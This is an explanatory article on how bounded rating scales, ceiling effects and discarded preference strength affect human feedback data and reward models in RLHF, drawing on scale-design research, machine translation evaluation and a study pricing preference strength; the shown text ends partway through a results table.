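# Bounded rating scales, ceiling effects and lost intensity in human preference data

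## How a judgement becomes a score and then a reward

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, ask large numbers of people, called raters, to judge the models' answers. Some raters score each answer on its own, for instance from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Others pick the better of two answers to the same question. The developers then use these judgements to train the model towards answers that people like. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits it with the success of ChatGPT's release.

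A rating scale is a fixed set or range of scores that a person may give. Researchers usually call a scale with only a few ordered categories a Likert-style scale. Every such scale has a highest score, so a rater who has given one answer 5 out of 5 cannot score a far better answer any higher. This causes a ceiling effect, in which differences disappear among items that all score at or near the top. The ratings then lose preference strength, or intensity, which is how much better a person finds one answer than another. Comparisons have no top score, but a simple choice between two answers does not record preference strength at all.

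### From an opinion to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the procedure that became the template for later work. The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors to help train GPT-3, a language model that often failed to do what users asked. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (the questions or instructions that a user types), and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for the kind of answer the contractors preferred.

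The last step used no human labels. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

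The rankings affect the language model only through the reward model. If a rater liked one answer much more than another but the record shows a tie, later stages of training can't recover the difference from that record. At best, the reward model can partly infer it from other judgements.

### What a score records

Ordinal data give only an order, like finishing places in a race. Cardinal data also give the sizes of differences, like temperatures, where the step from 10 to 15 degrees equals the step from 20 to 25. Scores from 1 to 5 may be only ordinal, even though they are numbers. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial on ordinal statistics for psychologists, point out that the distance between neighbouring options may vary. A respondent may see little difference between "completely disagree" and "moderately disagree", but a large one between "moderately disagree" and "moderately agree".

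The distinction matters when researchers average scores. Suppose two raters give one answer a 3 and a 5, and give another answer two 4s. Both answers average 4, but if the step from 4 to 5 is really twice as large as the step from 3 to 4, the first answer is better on average; if it is half as large, the second is. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, reviewed the articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, and found that every one that analysed ordinal data treated the scores as cardinal (which they call "metric"). They showed that this can produce effects where none exist and can hide real ones. It doesn't cause errors in every dataset, but according to Bürkner and Vuorre, finding out whether it did often requires fitting an ordinal model anyway.

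Those ordinal models rest on a picture of what happens when a person gives a score. The person first forms a judgement that can fall anywhere on a continuous line. This is the latent value, so called because nobody observes it. Cut points, or thresholds, divide the line into stretches, and the person reports the stretch into which the judgement falls. De Rooij, Breemer and colleagues (2025), in *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables*, draw it as a density curve sliced by vertical lines, where all values between two lines yield the same response. A five-point scale needs four cut points. In symbols, a person with latent value z gives the score k when

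t(k−1) < z ≤ t(k), with t(0) = −∞ and t(5) = +∞.

Judgements vary, so the model assigns a probability to each score. If F(t) is the chance that the latent value is at or below t, the chance of score k, which lies between cut points t(k−1) and t(k), is F(t(k)) − F(t(k−1)). In an example from Bürkner and Vuorre, latent values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the second category lies between cut points at −1 and 1, so its probability is 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68.

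The ceiling comes from the infinities at the two ends. A score of 4 places the judgement between two cut points, but a score of 5 places it above the highest cut point with no upper limit, so it means only "at least this good". The same is true of scales on which raters state how much better one answer is than another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models such ratings with cut points on the difference between two rewards, and its top category also extends to infinity.

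The reporting function is the rule by which a person turns latent values into scores. In this picture it is a staircase whose steps may have unequal widths and may be placed differently for different people. The continuous line of latent values is itself an assumption. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) warn in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that describing a person's preferences by a single reward may be unwarranted. Still, the picture is precise enough to show where information is lost.

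### Three answers and four kinds of loss

Suppose a rater judges three answers, A, B and C, with latent values of 3.1, 4.6 and 9, measured in steps of the scale. The rater rounds each value to the nearest whole number from 1 to 5, so the cut points are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and the scores are 3, 5 and 5. B is better than A by 1.5 steps and scores 2 points higher, but C is better than B by 4.4 steps and gets the same score.

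B and C tie because the scale censors values at its ends. Statisticians call a value censored when they know only that it lies beyond some limit. On a scale with no top, the rater would have given C a 9, and its scored lead over B would have been 4 points, close to the true 4.4. The error has no upper limit, because C would still have scored 5 if it had been worth 90.

*From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), an evaluation of language models for online counselling, contains a mild example of a ceiling effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were both rated "Good" on 73% of their outputs, and a separate ranking exercise was needed to tell them apart. The ceiling was mild because neither model came near 100%, and the ratings did separate most of the other models, which ranged from 39% down to 5%. The paper describes the simple categories as generally sufficient for the task.

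Rounding within categories does less damage. It shifts each value by at most half a step and the gap between two values by at most one step. It can still distort close comparisons. For example, 3.6 and 4.4 both become 4, while 4.4 and 4.6 become 4 and 5. With many raters these errors tend to cancel, because some people's judgements land just above a cut point and others' just below, but censoring errors at the top of the scale don't cancel because they all point downwards.

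In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a paper from Nvidia, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score two answers separately on a five-point scale and then choose between them. When the two helpfulness scores were equal, raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. This figure pools ties at all levels of the scale, so it reflects rounding as well as censoring. Across the whole dataset, the difference in scores correlated strongly with the stated preference (0.90). A five-point scale can therefore be a good guide to preferences for most pairs, even if it is a poor one when the answers are close.

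Raters also differ in how they use the scale. Suppose two colleagues share the first rater's latent values. The strict one has cut points at 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the lenient one has them at 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Answer | Latent value | First rater | Strict rater | Lenient rater | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.3 |
| B | 4.6 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.3 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

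The raters agree about the answers, yet they give B a 5, a 3 and a 5. Averaging the scores also distorts the gaps between answers. B's mean is 1.0 higher than A's and C's is 0.7 higher than B's, although the real gap between B and C is the larger one.

The last loss occurs when each judgement is reduced to a winner and a loser. If asked to compare B with C, all three raters choose C, which restores an order that two of them had scored as a tie. But "C over B" and "B over A" are recorded in the same form, without the 4.4 or the 1.5. Developers sometimes discard the strength of a preference even when they have collected it. Lambert notes that some early RLHF work on language models collected preferences on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other, and then kept only the direction for training the reward model.

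### From the record to a reward

To learn rewards from comparisons, developers need a formula that connects a continuous quantity to a choice. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the chance of preferring one answer depend on the difference between the two answers' rewards:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When the two rewards are equal, the chance that A is chosen is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's reward rises relative to the other answer's. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all recorded comparisons, which raises the reward of each chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, stress that comparisons can identify only differences between rewards.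 Adding 100 to every reward leaves all the predicted choices the same.

No rater supplied sizes for these differences, so the formula derives them from how consistently raters prefer one option to the other. If the example's units were those of the formula, raters would pick B over A 82% of the time and C over B 98.8% of the time. Doubling C's lead over B to 8.8 would raise the second figure to 99.985%. Wang and colleagues used three to five raters per pair, which is too few to distinguish 98.8% from 99.985%.

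Human error makes strong preferences even harder to tell apart. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between short clips. It assumes a 10% chance that a person responds at random. Under that assumption, no preference rate can exceed 95%, however large the gap between two clips. So a Bradley-Terry reward measures how consistently people pick the same winner, and it reflects how strongly they prefer it only to the extent that people choose more consistently when they care more.

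A regression reward model learns from scores instead. Its loss is the squared error

(r(x, y) − s)²,

where s is the score that a rater gave to answer y for prompt x. Wang and colleagues trained such models on helpfulness scores that ran from 0 to 4. Here the ceiling of the scale becomes the target for the reward. For answer C in the example, a predicted reward of 9 costs (9 − 5)² = 16, and a predicted reward of 5 costs nothing.

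Squared error also treats the steps of the scale as equal, an assumption some developers avoid. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model for user feedback on four levels, with an ordinal loss that makes no assumption about the distances between them. The model's final reward is still the expected level, so it cannot exceed 4.

The sizes matter because they affect the result of reinforcement learning. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty, with weight τ, for moving away from the model they started with. As Liu and colleagues set out, the best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/τ), then rescales the results to sum to one. With τ = 1, the true gap of 4.4 would multiply the odds of C against B by about 81, but the recorded tie leaves them unchanged. Between A and B, the recorded gap of 2 is too large and multiplies the odds by 7.4, while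 the true gap of 1.5 would multiply them by 4.5.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the need for a separate reward model by rearranging this solution to express an answer's reward as β log(π/πref), plus a term that cancels when two answers are compared. Here π is the answer's probability under the model being trained, πref is its probability under the starting model, and β is the same weight as τ. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that trains the language model directly on pairs of answers: −log σ(β[log(π(chosen)/πref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/πref(rejected))]).

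### Why most developers collect comparisons

Lambert reports that the common practice is to train on relative judgements and keep any scores as supplementary data. This is partly because comparisons take little effort. Raters in the 2017 experiments watched clips one to two seconds long and typically needed three to five seconds to choose. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people could compare more easily than they could score, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted. Casper and colleagues list several problems with numerical scores: people often do not know how to quantify success, their scores are poorly calibrated, different raters are less consistent with one another, and the order in which examples appear affects the result.

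Cut points give another reason to ask raters for comparisons. The strict and lenient raters in the table give the same score only to C, but they make the same choices when asked to pick between answers, because comparing two answers directly doesn't require cut points. Comparisons therefore avoid censoring, rounding and differences in how raters use the scale. Raters can still disagree about the answers themselves. Casper and colleagues cite three large projects in which agreement among raters, or between raters and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77%.

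Comparisons avoid the ceiling only when people make them directly. Developers often build pairs from scores instead. For UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, they paired the highest-scored answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scored one. Under that rule, B and C, which both scored 5, would never be paired, so the scale's ceiling would also limit the comparisons. Wang and colleagues tried deriving preferences from score differences and found that they worked comparatively poorly for Bradley-Terry training. They guess that people who score answers one at a time have different expectations of the task from people who rank them.

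A simple choice between two answers doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers one. Newer losses can use that strength where raters have stated it, but the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss can't, and Casper and colleagues give an example of how this can distort rewards. Suppose a rater always values plain answers at 1. The rater values ambitious answers at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their merit in the other 60% and values them at 0. Plain answers then win 60% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model gives them a reward that is higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, although the ambitious answers are worth 4 on average.

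A scale from 1 to 5 would do better here, despite its ceiling. A rater who rounded these values to fit the scale would give every plain answer a 1. Ambitious answers would get a 5 in 40% of cases and a 1 in the rest, for an average of 2.6. Their lead would shrink from 3 to 1.6, but they would still correctly rank above the plain answers.

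## Choosing the number of points, the labels and the end points

The top score on a scale covers everything above the last cut point, so an obvious remedy for a ceiling effect is to offer more scores. Psychologists have argued about the right number since at least 1924, mostly using evidence from questionnaires. A designer also has to word the labels, choose between a slider and fixed categories, and decide whether to include a midpoint and how many answers to show a rater at once.

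### How many points

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, most of them undergraduates at the University of Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they knew. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service, such as promptness, on ten scales with 2 to 11 categories and on a 101-point scale from 0 to 100. Every scale ran from "very poor" to "very good". One to three weeks later, 129 people filled in the questionnaire again. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between people's first and second scores. Criterion validity is the correlation between the five ratings taken together and a separate overall rating from 0 to 100.

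| Categories | Test-retest reliability | Criterion validity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Scales with two to four categories did worst, and the gains mostly stopped at about seven. The 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than the eight- and nine-point scales. The five-point scale did not differ significantly from any other on either measure. Respondents liked the 10-point scale best, followed closely by the seven- and nine-point scales. The design may understate the differences, since people who answer the same questions eleven times in one sitting can remember their earlier answers. But Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories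 on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales*, reached similar conclusions. They recommend at least four categories, see little gain beyond seven, and warn that people make new errors when they can't tell the options apart.

Adding more points to a scale eventually improves precision very little, because the rounding error becomes small compared with the rater's inconsistency. If latent values fall evenly across each step of a scale, rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.29 steps. Suppose a rater's judgement of an answer also varies from day to day with a standard deviation of one step. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(1² + 0.29²) ≈ 1.04 steps. Splitting every step in two reduces the total to 1.01 of the original steps, or by about 3%. For a very consistent rater, whose judgement varies by only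 0.3 steps, the total falls by about 20%, from 0.42 to 0.33.

The closest evidence on AI answers comes from *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers compared the average human scores with the average model scores using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls when they differ in order, spread or level. The ICC was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

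This is weak evidence about the number of points. The raters could give fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the 0–5 scale allowed distinctions as fine as the 0–100 scale did. The experiment therefore tested the numbers at the ends, and it found no steady trend, since the middle scale, 0–10, came out worst overall. But 0–10 came out best on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions that resembles RLHF data more than most of the other benchmarks (0.570, against 0.517 for 0–5 and 0.470 for 0–100), though with only 25 items.

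On the 0–5 scale, people and models differed on MT-Bench by only 8.5% of the scale's length, the smallest gap on any of the six benchmarks, yet their ICC was also the lowest. The ICC measures disagreement relative to the spread between items, so the MT-Bench items must have received similar average scores. Bunching at the top of the scale would produce this pattern, but so would answers that were about equally good.

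Changing the end points also changed the models' judgements. After rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, Li and colleagues found that the average agreement between a model's own scores on the three scales was 0.958 for questions about moral choices but only 0.740 for the open-ended answers in MT-Bench. For open-ended answers, multiplying a model's score out of 5 by 20 therefore doesn't reliably give the score it would have given out of 100.

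Raters sometimes make little use of the middle of a scale. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the kind of questions that peer reviewers ask about scientific papers. In a pilot, they themselves rated questions from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. A quarter of the way through, more than 85% of the ratings were 1s or 5s, so they replaced each scale with a yes/no judgement.

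Extra points in the middle would have gone unused here. "Does the question point to specific content in the paper?" may be close to a yes/no matter. If so, the 5s simply meant yes, and the yes/no version lost little. But the 5s could also reflect a ceiling effect, and yes/no answers can't distinguish between the two explanations. Adding up the three judgements gives a total from 0 to 3, which restores some gradation, although it counts how many criteria a question meets and ignores how well it meets them. Questions by human reviewers averaged 1.57, so the total left room for higher scores.

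### Midpoints, labels and sliders

An odd number of categories gives raters a neutral middle. Preston and Colman found that reliability rose smoothly from four to eight categories, with no visible effect of having a middle. They did not test whether people pick the middle because they are indifferent or because they would rather not decide. The choice between odd and even matters more when raters compare two answers, because the middle then means a tie. An eight-point preference scale has no middle, so raters must favor one answer even if they see no difference.

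Labels matter more for the ceiling, because they influence where raters place the cut points. More answers will earn a top score that means "very good" than one that means "could not be better". The best evidence on labels comes from machine translation. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that agreement between raters rose after organisers of the field's main competition added fuller descriptions to their 0–100 scale in 2022.

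That paper introduced ESA, a method in which a rater highlights the errors in a translation and then scores it from 0 to 100 on a slider with short descriptions at 0, 33, 66 and 100. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested a version with steps of 5 and five described bands. The top band, from 85 to 100, is for translations that convey the full meaning, read naturally and need little or no proofreading.

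The new version cut the average difference between two professional translators' scores for the same translation from 15.9 points to 13.4. Scoring took slightly longer, at 167 seconds per passage instead of 151, and the ranking of translation systems was about equally stable. The new version also had rewritten guidelines and a tutorial, so the steps and labels may explain only part of the improvement. Still, reducing the available scores from 101 to 21 did no visible harm. When translators scored the same translation twice with the slider, their two scores differed by 5.9 points on average, so a one-point difference meant little.

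Coarse scales aren't better in general. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated generated text more consistently on continuous or fine-grained scales than on coarse ones. Sliders, which the PRISM dataset of chatbot ratings also used, probably offer more precision than raters' judgments have, while two or three categories offer less.

### The other answers a rater has seen

Labels fix the cut points only loosely, because raters also adjust to what they have been shown. In *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, Parducci describes a 1968 experiment in which people won small sums of money and rated each win from 1 (very dissatisfying) to 7 (very satisfying). One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly amounts near the top of that range. The other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly amounts near the bottom. Both groups won 14 cents on average, but the first group's mean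 rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4.

Parducci's range-frequency theory explains the gap. A person's judgement J of an item is a compromise between its position in the range of items seen (R) and its rank among them (F):

J = wR + (1 − w)F, with R = (s − lowest)/(highest − lowest) and F = (rank − 1)/(N − 1).

Here s is the item's value, N is the number of items, and items are ranked from worst to best. *Theories of Contextual Judgement*, a short summary of the field, puts w at about 0.5. J runs from 0 to 1, so on a five-point scale the predicted score is 1 + 4J.

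Suppose a rater sees five answers worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Then a better model replaces the best answer with one worth 10. With w = 0.5, the theory predicts these average scores:

| Answer's value | Score when the best is worth 6 | Score when the best is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Best | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Mean score | 3.00 | 2.70 |

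For the answer worth 5 in the second set, R is 3/8 and F is 3/4, so J is 0.5625 and the score is 3.25. The answers' average worth rose from 4.0 to 4.8, but their mean score fell. The best answer's lead over the next one grew from 1 to 5 in worth but only from 1 to 1.75 in score, and the score lead grew only because the next answer was marked down. Parducci predicts the same effect in the money experiment, where replacing half of the 21-cent wins with 30-cent wins should lower the group's mean satisfaction from 4.5 to 4.0.

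Researchers have found such effects with lifted weights, sizes of squares and the sweetness of lemonade. Experiments have given mixed results on whether marking a point on a line, as with a slider, avoids them. Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* describes a rival theory in which people use the average and the extremes to imagine a bell curve, then judge each item by its rank on that curve. Under either theory, a score depends partly on the rest of the batch, so a 4 given last year may mean something different from a 4 given this year if the models have improved.

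The order of items also affects ratings. In *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, Unkelbach (2014) describes how, at the start of a series, good performances get lower ratings than they would later and bad ones get higher ratings. He suggests this happens because judges are still working out how to turn what they see into categories. Practice items and letting judges revise early scores ought to help.

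Showing several answers at once gives raters a common context from the start. In a larger trial, Zouhar and colleagues put one to four translations of the same text on each screen. With three per screen, the time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two annotators fell from 20 points to 17. Having a stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about half a point out of 100, far less than Parducci's results might suggest. But each annotator eventually saw every translation of a text over several screens, so the trial could not measure how scores would change if the whole pool of translations improved.

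The side-by-side view also did not spread out the best translations. The gap between the highest and lowest system averages shrank from 22.4 points to 18.7. The human translation rose from fifth place to third, so how translations are presented can change their ranking even when the effect on single scores looks small.

### What happened in machine translation

Translation researchers have long used a 101-point scale to judge systems that kept improving. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where people judge competing systems, used scores for adequacy and fluency in 2006 and 2007, and then rankings. In 2017 it adopted direct assessment, in which a person reads one translation and scores it from 0 to 100.

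By 2023 these scores no longer separated systems well. Kocmi and colleagues show that for English to German, direct assessment left many systems in a single cluster, meaning a group with no statistically significant differences. Error-based scores separated more of the same systems. They also put a professional human translation alone at the top, while direct assessment put it in the second cluster, which is a mistake only if the human translation really was the best.

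Raters had a 101-point scale, so a lack of points can't explain this. Kocmi and colleagues attribute it to noisy scores, which many more ratings would have averaged out at extra cost, and to a tendency to judge fluency more than accuracy. A ceiling effect may have contributed, but their comparison doesn't isolate it.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the error-based method, trained professionals mark every error in a translation and classify it by type and severity. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) gives the usual penalties: 25 for text that is not a translation at all, 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. A passage with one major and two minor errors scores 7, and lower is better. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement between MQM raters of 0.584 for English to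 German and 0.412 for Chinese to English, significantly higher than with direct assessment.

MQM has no worst score, since a longer text can always contain more errors, but its best score is 0, given to a translation with no marked errors. A translation therefore reaches the ceiling when a rater finds no errors in it, and raters differ greatly in how many they find. In the same translations, WMT's experts marked 3.37 errors per passage, while the MQM annotators hired by Kocmi and colleagues marked 0.53.

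MQM can also cost up to ten times as much per passage as direct assessment. In ESA, a compromise between the two, raters mark errors as major or minor, without classifying them further, and then give a score from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. In a comparison of 12 systems and a human translation, ESA ordered 94.9% of the pairs the same way as WMT's own MQM scores. A repeat of MQM did equally well, and direct assessment did clearly worse. Scores calculated only from the errors marked in ESA were less accurate than the raters' own 0–100 scores, so the raters' scores included information that the error count missed.

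WMT adopted ESA in 2024. In 2025, it used ESA for human evaluation of all but two language pairs, which used MQM (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The organisers also made the test harder by using a model to estimate how difficult each source text would be to translate, then keeping the most difficult news articles, speech transcripts and social media posts. Harder texts move scores away from the top of the scale without changing the scale itself. Developers who collect ratings of chatbot answers could do the same with harder prompts.

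WMT (2026) chose contrastive ESA, the side-by-side version, as its 2026 standard for testing automatic measures of quality. Scores still cluster near the top of the scale. *Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes an automatic evaluation system, follows a WMT task in treating a passage as error-free if it has no marked errors and scores at least 85, so a passage with no marked errors is treated the same whether it scores 85 or 100.

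*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machine translations now beat human reference translations on accuracy, and that different scoring methods rank the systems differently. The paper's own method, RATE, has five levels of error severity and, as *Beyond Prompts* (2026) explains, separate scores for accuracy and fluency. When nearly all systems are accurate, the fluency score can still tell them apart. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had annotators review an earlier set of marked errors. The second pass improved the annotations mainly by finding errors the first had missed, which lets raters distinguish translations that had seemed equally free of errors.

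### What finer scales recover

The answers A, B and C from the earlier example, worth 3.1, 4.6 and 9, show how adding points inside a scale differs from moving its end. The rater again rounds each value to the nearest available score.

| Scale | A | B | C | C's lead over B (true lead 4.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, whole points | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 to 5, half points | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 5, tenths | 3.1 | 4.6 | 5 | 0.4 |
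| 1 to 10, whole points of the same size | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

Half points break the tie between B and C, and tenths record A and B exactly. But C's recorded lead stays well below 4.4, because C still can't score above 5. Adding points reduces rounding, but it doesn't prevent censoring above the top label or make a strict rater more lenient.

Extending the scale to 10 works only if raters keep the old meaning of the first five scores. Range-frequency theory gives reason to doubt that they will, since people tend to spread the items they are shown across the scale they are given. The experiments on scale length don't settle this. Preston and Colman labelled the ends of every scale "very poor" and "very good", so their extra categories only divided the same range more finely. A designer who expects many answers to reach the top would do better to describe a higher end point and show raters an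 example answer for each level, so that the lower scores keep their meaning.

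## Measuring preference strength without a rating scale

A developer can avoid ceiling effects by replacing rating scales with comparisons, which have no top score, but comparisons don't record how much each difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that, for this reason, even an unlimited number of comparisons can't always identify the best model. Researchers have tried to recover preference strength by asking raters to put a price on an improvement, allocate a limited number of votes, or say which of two preferences is stronger. They can also time how long raters take to choose.

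### What comparisons leave open

Suppose model 1 gives accurate advice on a medical question and model 2 gives dangerous advice. On a second prompt, their answers are identical except that model 1 makes an obvious spelling mistake. Raters would pick the accurate advice and the correct spelling nearly every time, so the record would show one clear win for each model.

Whitfill and Slocum turn this kind of case into a proof:

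1. Take two models that differ only on two prompts. Model 1 has the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 has the better answer to the second.
2. Imagine two developers who agree on which answer is better for each prompt but weigh the prompts differently. One prefers model 1 overall, and the other prefers model 2.
3. Both developers would make the same choices between answers to the same prompt, so their datasets are identical, whatever the size.
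4. A training algorithm that sees only these comparisons gets the same input from both developers and must return the same model.
5. Whichever model it returns, one developer gets the worse one.

Therefore, no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can pick the best model for every possible set of preferences. This includes both RLHF with an ordinary reward model and DPO.

Preference strength matters only when developers face trade-offs. If a model could give the best available answer to every prompt, ranking the answers would be enough to find it. In practice, training improves some answers and makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than at the start, although the average loss fell.

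The proof also assumes that raters always choose the better answer. Real raters are less consistent, and a Bradley-Terry model uses their inconsistency to estimate how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum reply that consistency is a poor guide to importance, since the spelling fix and the medical correction both win almost every time. They add that most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair, so nobody can observe how often one answer would win. This second reply is weaker, because a reward model can learn from many similar pairs. But in the spelling example, the model would only learn that raters reliably reject both spelling mistakes and medical errors.

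What the comparisons lack is a common unit. Whitfill and Slocum show that two reward functions r and r′ rank all models the same way exactly when

r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The constant b may differ between prompts, but a must be the same for all. Comparisons within prompts don't fix a shared a, so the same difference in reward could mean a large improvement on one prompt and a tiny one on another. In one of their illustrations, one model corrects a medical error, which is worth 100, and the other does better on two other prompts, which is worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better overall.

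### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum use money as the common unit for preference strength. A rater ranks the better answer first and enters the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Economists call this amount willingness to pay.

The earlier answers A, B and C have quality values of 3.1, 4.6 and 9. A rater who values each point of quality at $1 would pay $1.50 to move from A to B and $4.40 to move from B to C. If C had a quality value of 90, the rater would pay $85.40 to move from B to C, because the payment isn't limited by a top score.

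The reward model then learns to match the payment w for moving from answer y to answer y′:

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

The DPO version, which Whitfill and Slocum call cardinal DPO (CDPO), replaces each reward with β log(π/πref). They prove that the reward-model version selects the best model available when it has payments for every pair of answers to every prompt. The proof assumes that payments equal true differences in value, and that an extra dollar matters equally to a rater however much they have already spent.

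Nobody in Whitfill and Slocum's study actually paid, but they cite a 2005 meta-analysis in support of the view that stated and real payments don't differ greatly. Uniform exaggeration would do no harm, since doubling every payment only doubles *a*. Uneven exaggeration would do harm by changing the trade-offs that the model learns. For example, a rater might double the price of medical corrections because that seems responsible, but price everything else honestly.

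Wealth also affects payments, because $50 may mean less to a rich rater than $5 does to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's payments by their standard deviation. This removes differences in wealth along with any real difference in how much the raters care, so it doesn't settle how to compare money values between people. They also suggest having raters pay out of a fixed budget. That would make raters weigh one improvement against another, but it would bring back a ceiling, because no improvement could receive more than the whole budget.

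### The CardinalPrefs experiments

To test the idea, Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, some undergraduates and some experienced freelancers. The labellers gave over 25,000 judgements on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and from an Anthropic dataset. The researchers released the results as CardinalPrefs. Some of the values are not in dollars, because the team also tried setting one reference improvement to 1 and asking labellers to value all the others relative to it.

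Two examples suggest that the values reflect the strength of preference. A labeller gave a value of 6.34 for preferring a full answer about data structures to one that was only a spreadsheet error message. The value was 0.13 for two accurate answers about the term "nuclear family", one of which was more formal and informative.

The labels are noisy, though. On a small shared set, the labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time, towards the lower end of the range that Casper and colleagues cite for RLHF projects. Each judgement used for training came from one person, so no second judgement could offset a careless price. The labellers said naming a price made each judgement take about 6–10% longer. At 10%, a budget for 25,000 plain comparisons would cover about 22,700 with prices.

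To check quality, Whitfill and Slocum compared how well models trained with CDPO and DPO predicted payments left out of training. CDPO's squared error was 56% lower. This is weak evidence that the payments measure preference strength, because CDPO, unlike DPO, trains on squared error. A method trained that way can lower its error just by keeping its predictions close to the average payment.

Their first training experiment gives better evidence. It used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which model they preferred overall. Labellers also compared and priced the answers to each prompt. These judgements were then used in each of the two methods to determine which model should get more weight in a mixture of the pair.

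CDPO favoured the right model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. They disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3% (either choice counted as right if the labeller was indifferent). Comparisons alone therefore usually led to the right model, but payments helped when the two methods disagreed. The result may somewhat overstate the benefit of payments, because the same labellers priced the answers and judged the models, and because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

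A second experiment used simulated preferences. A reward model supplied exact preference strengths for pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, and the researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on either the strengths (CDPO) or only the winners (DPO). CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that strengths would be worth collecting even if they could afford only a tenth as many labels. That may be true of exact strengths, but human payments contain much more error.

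The third experiment trained the same model on the real CardinalPrefs data:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
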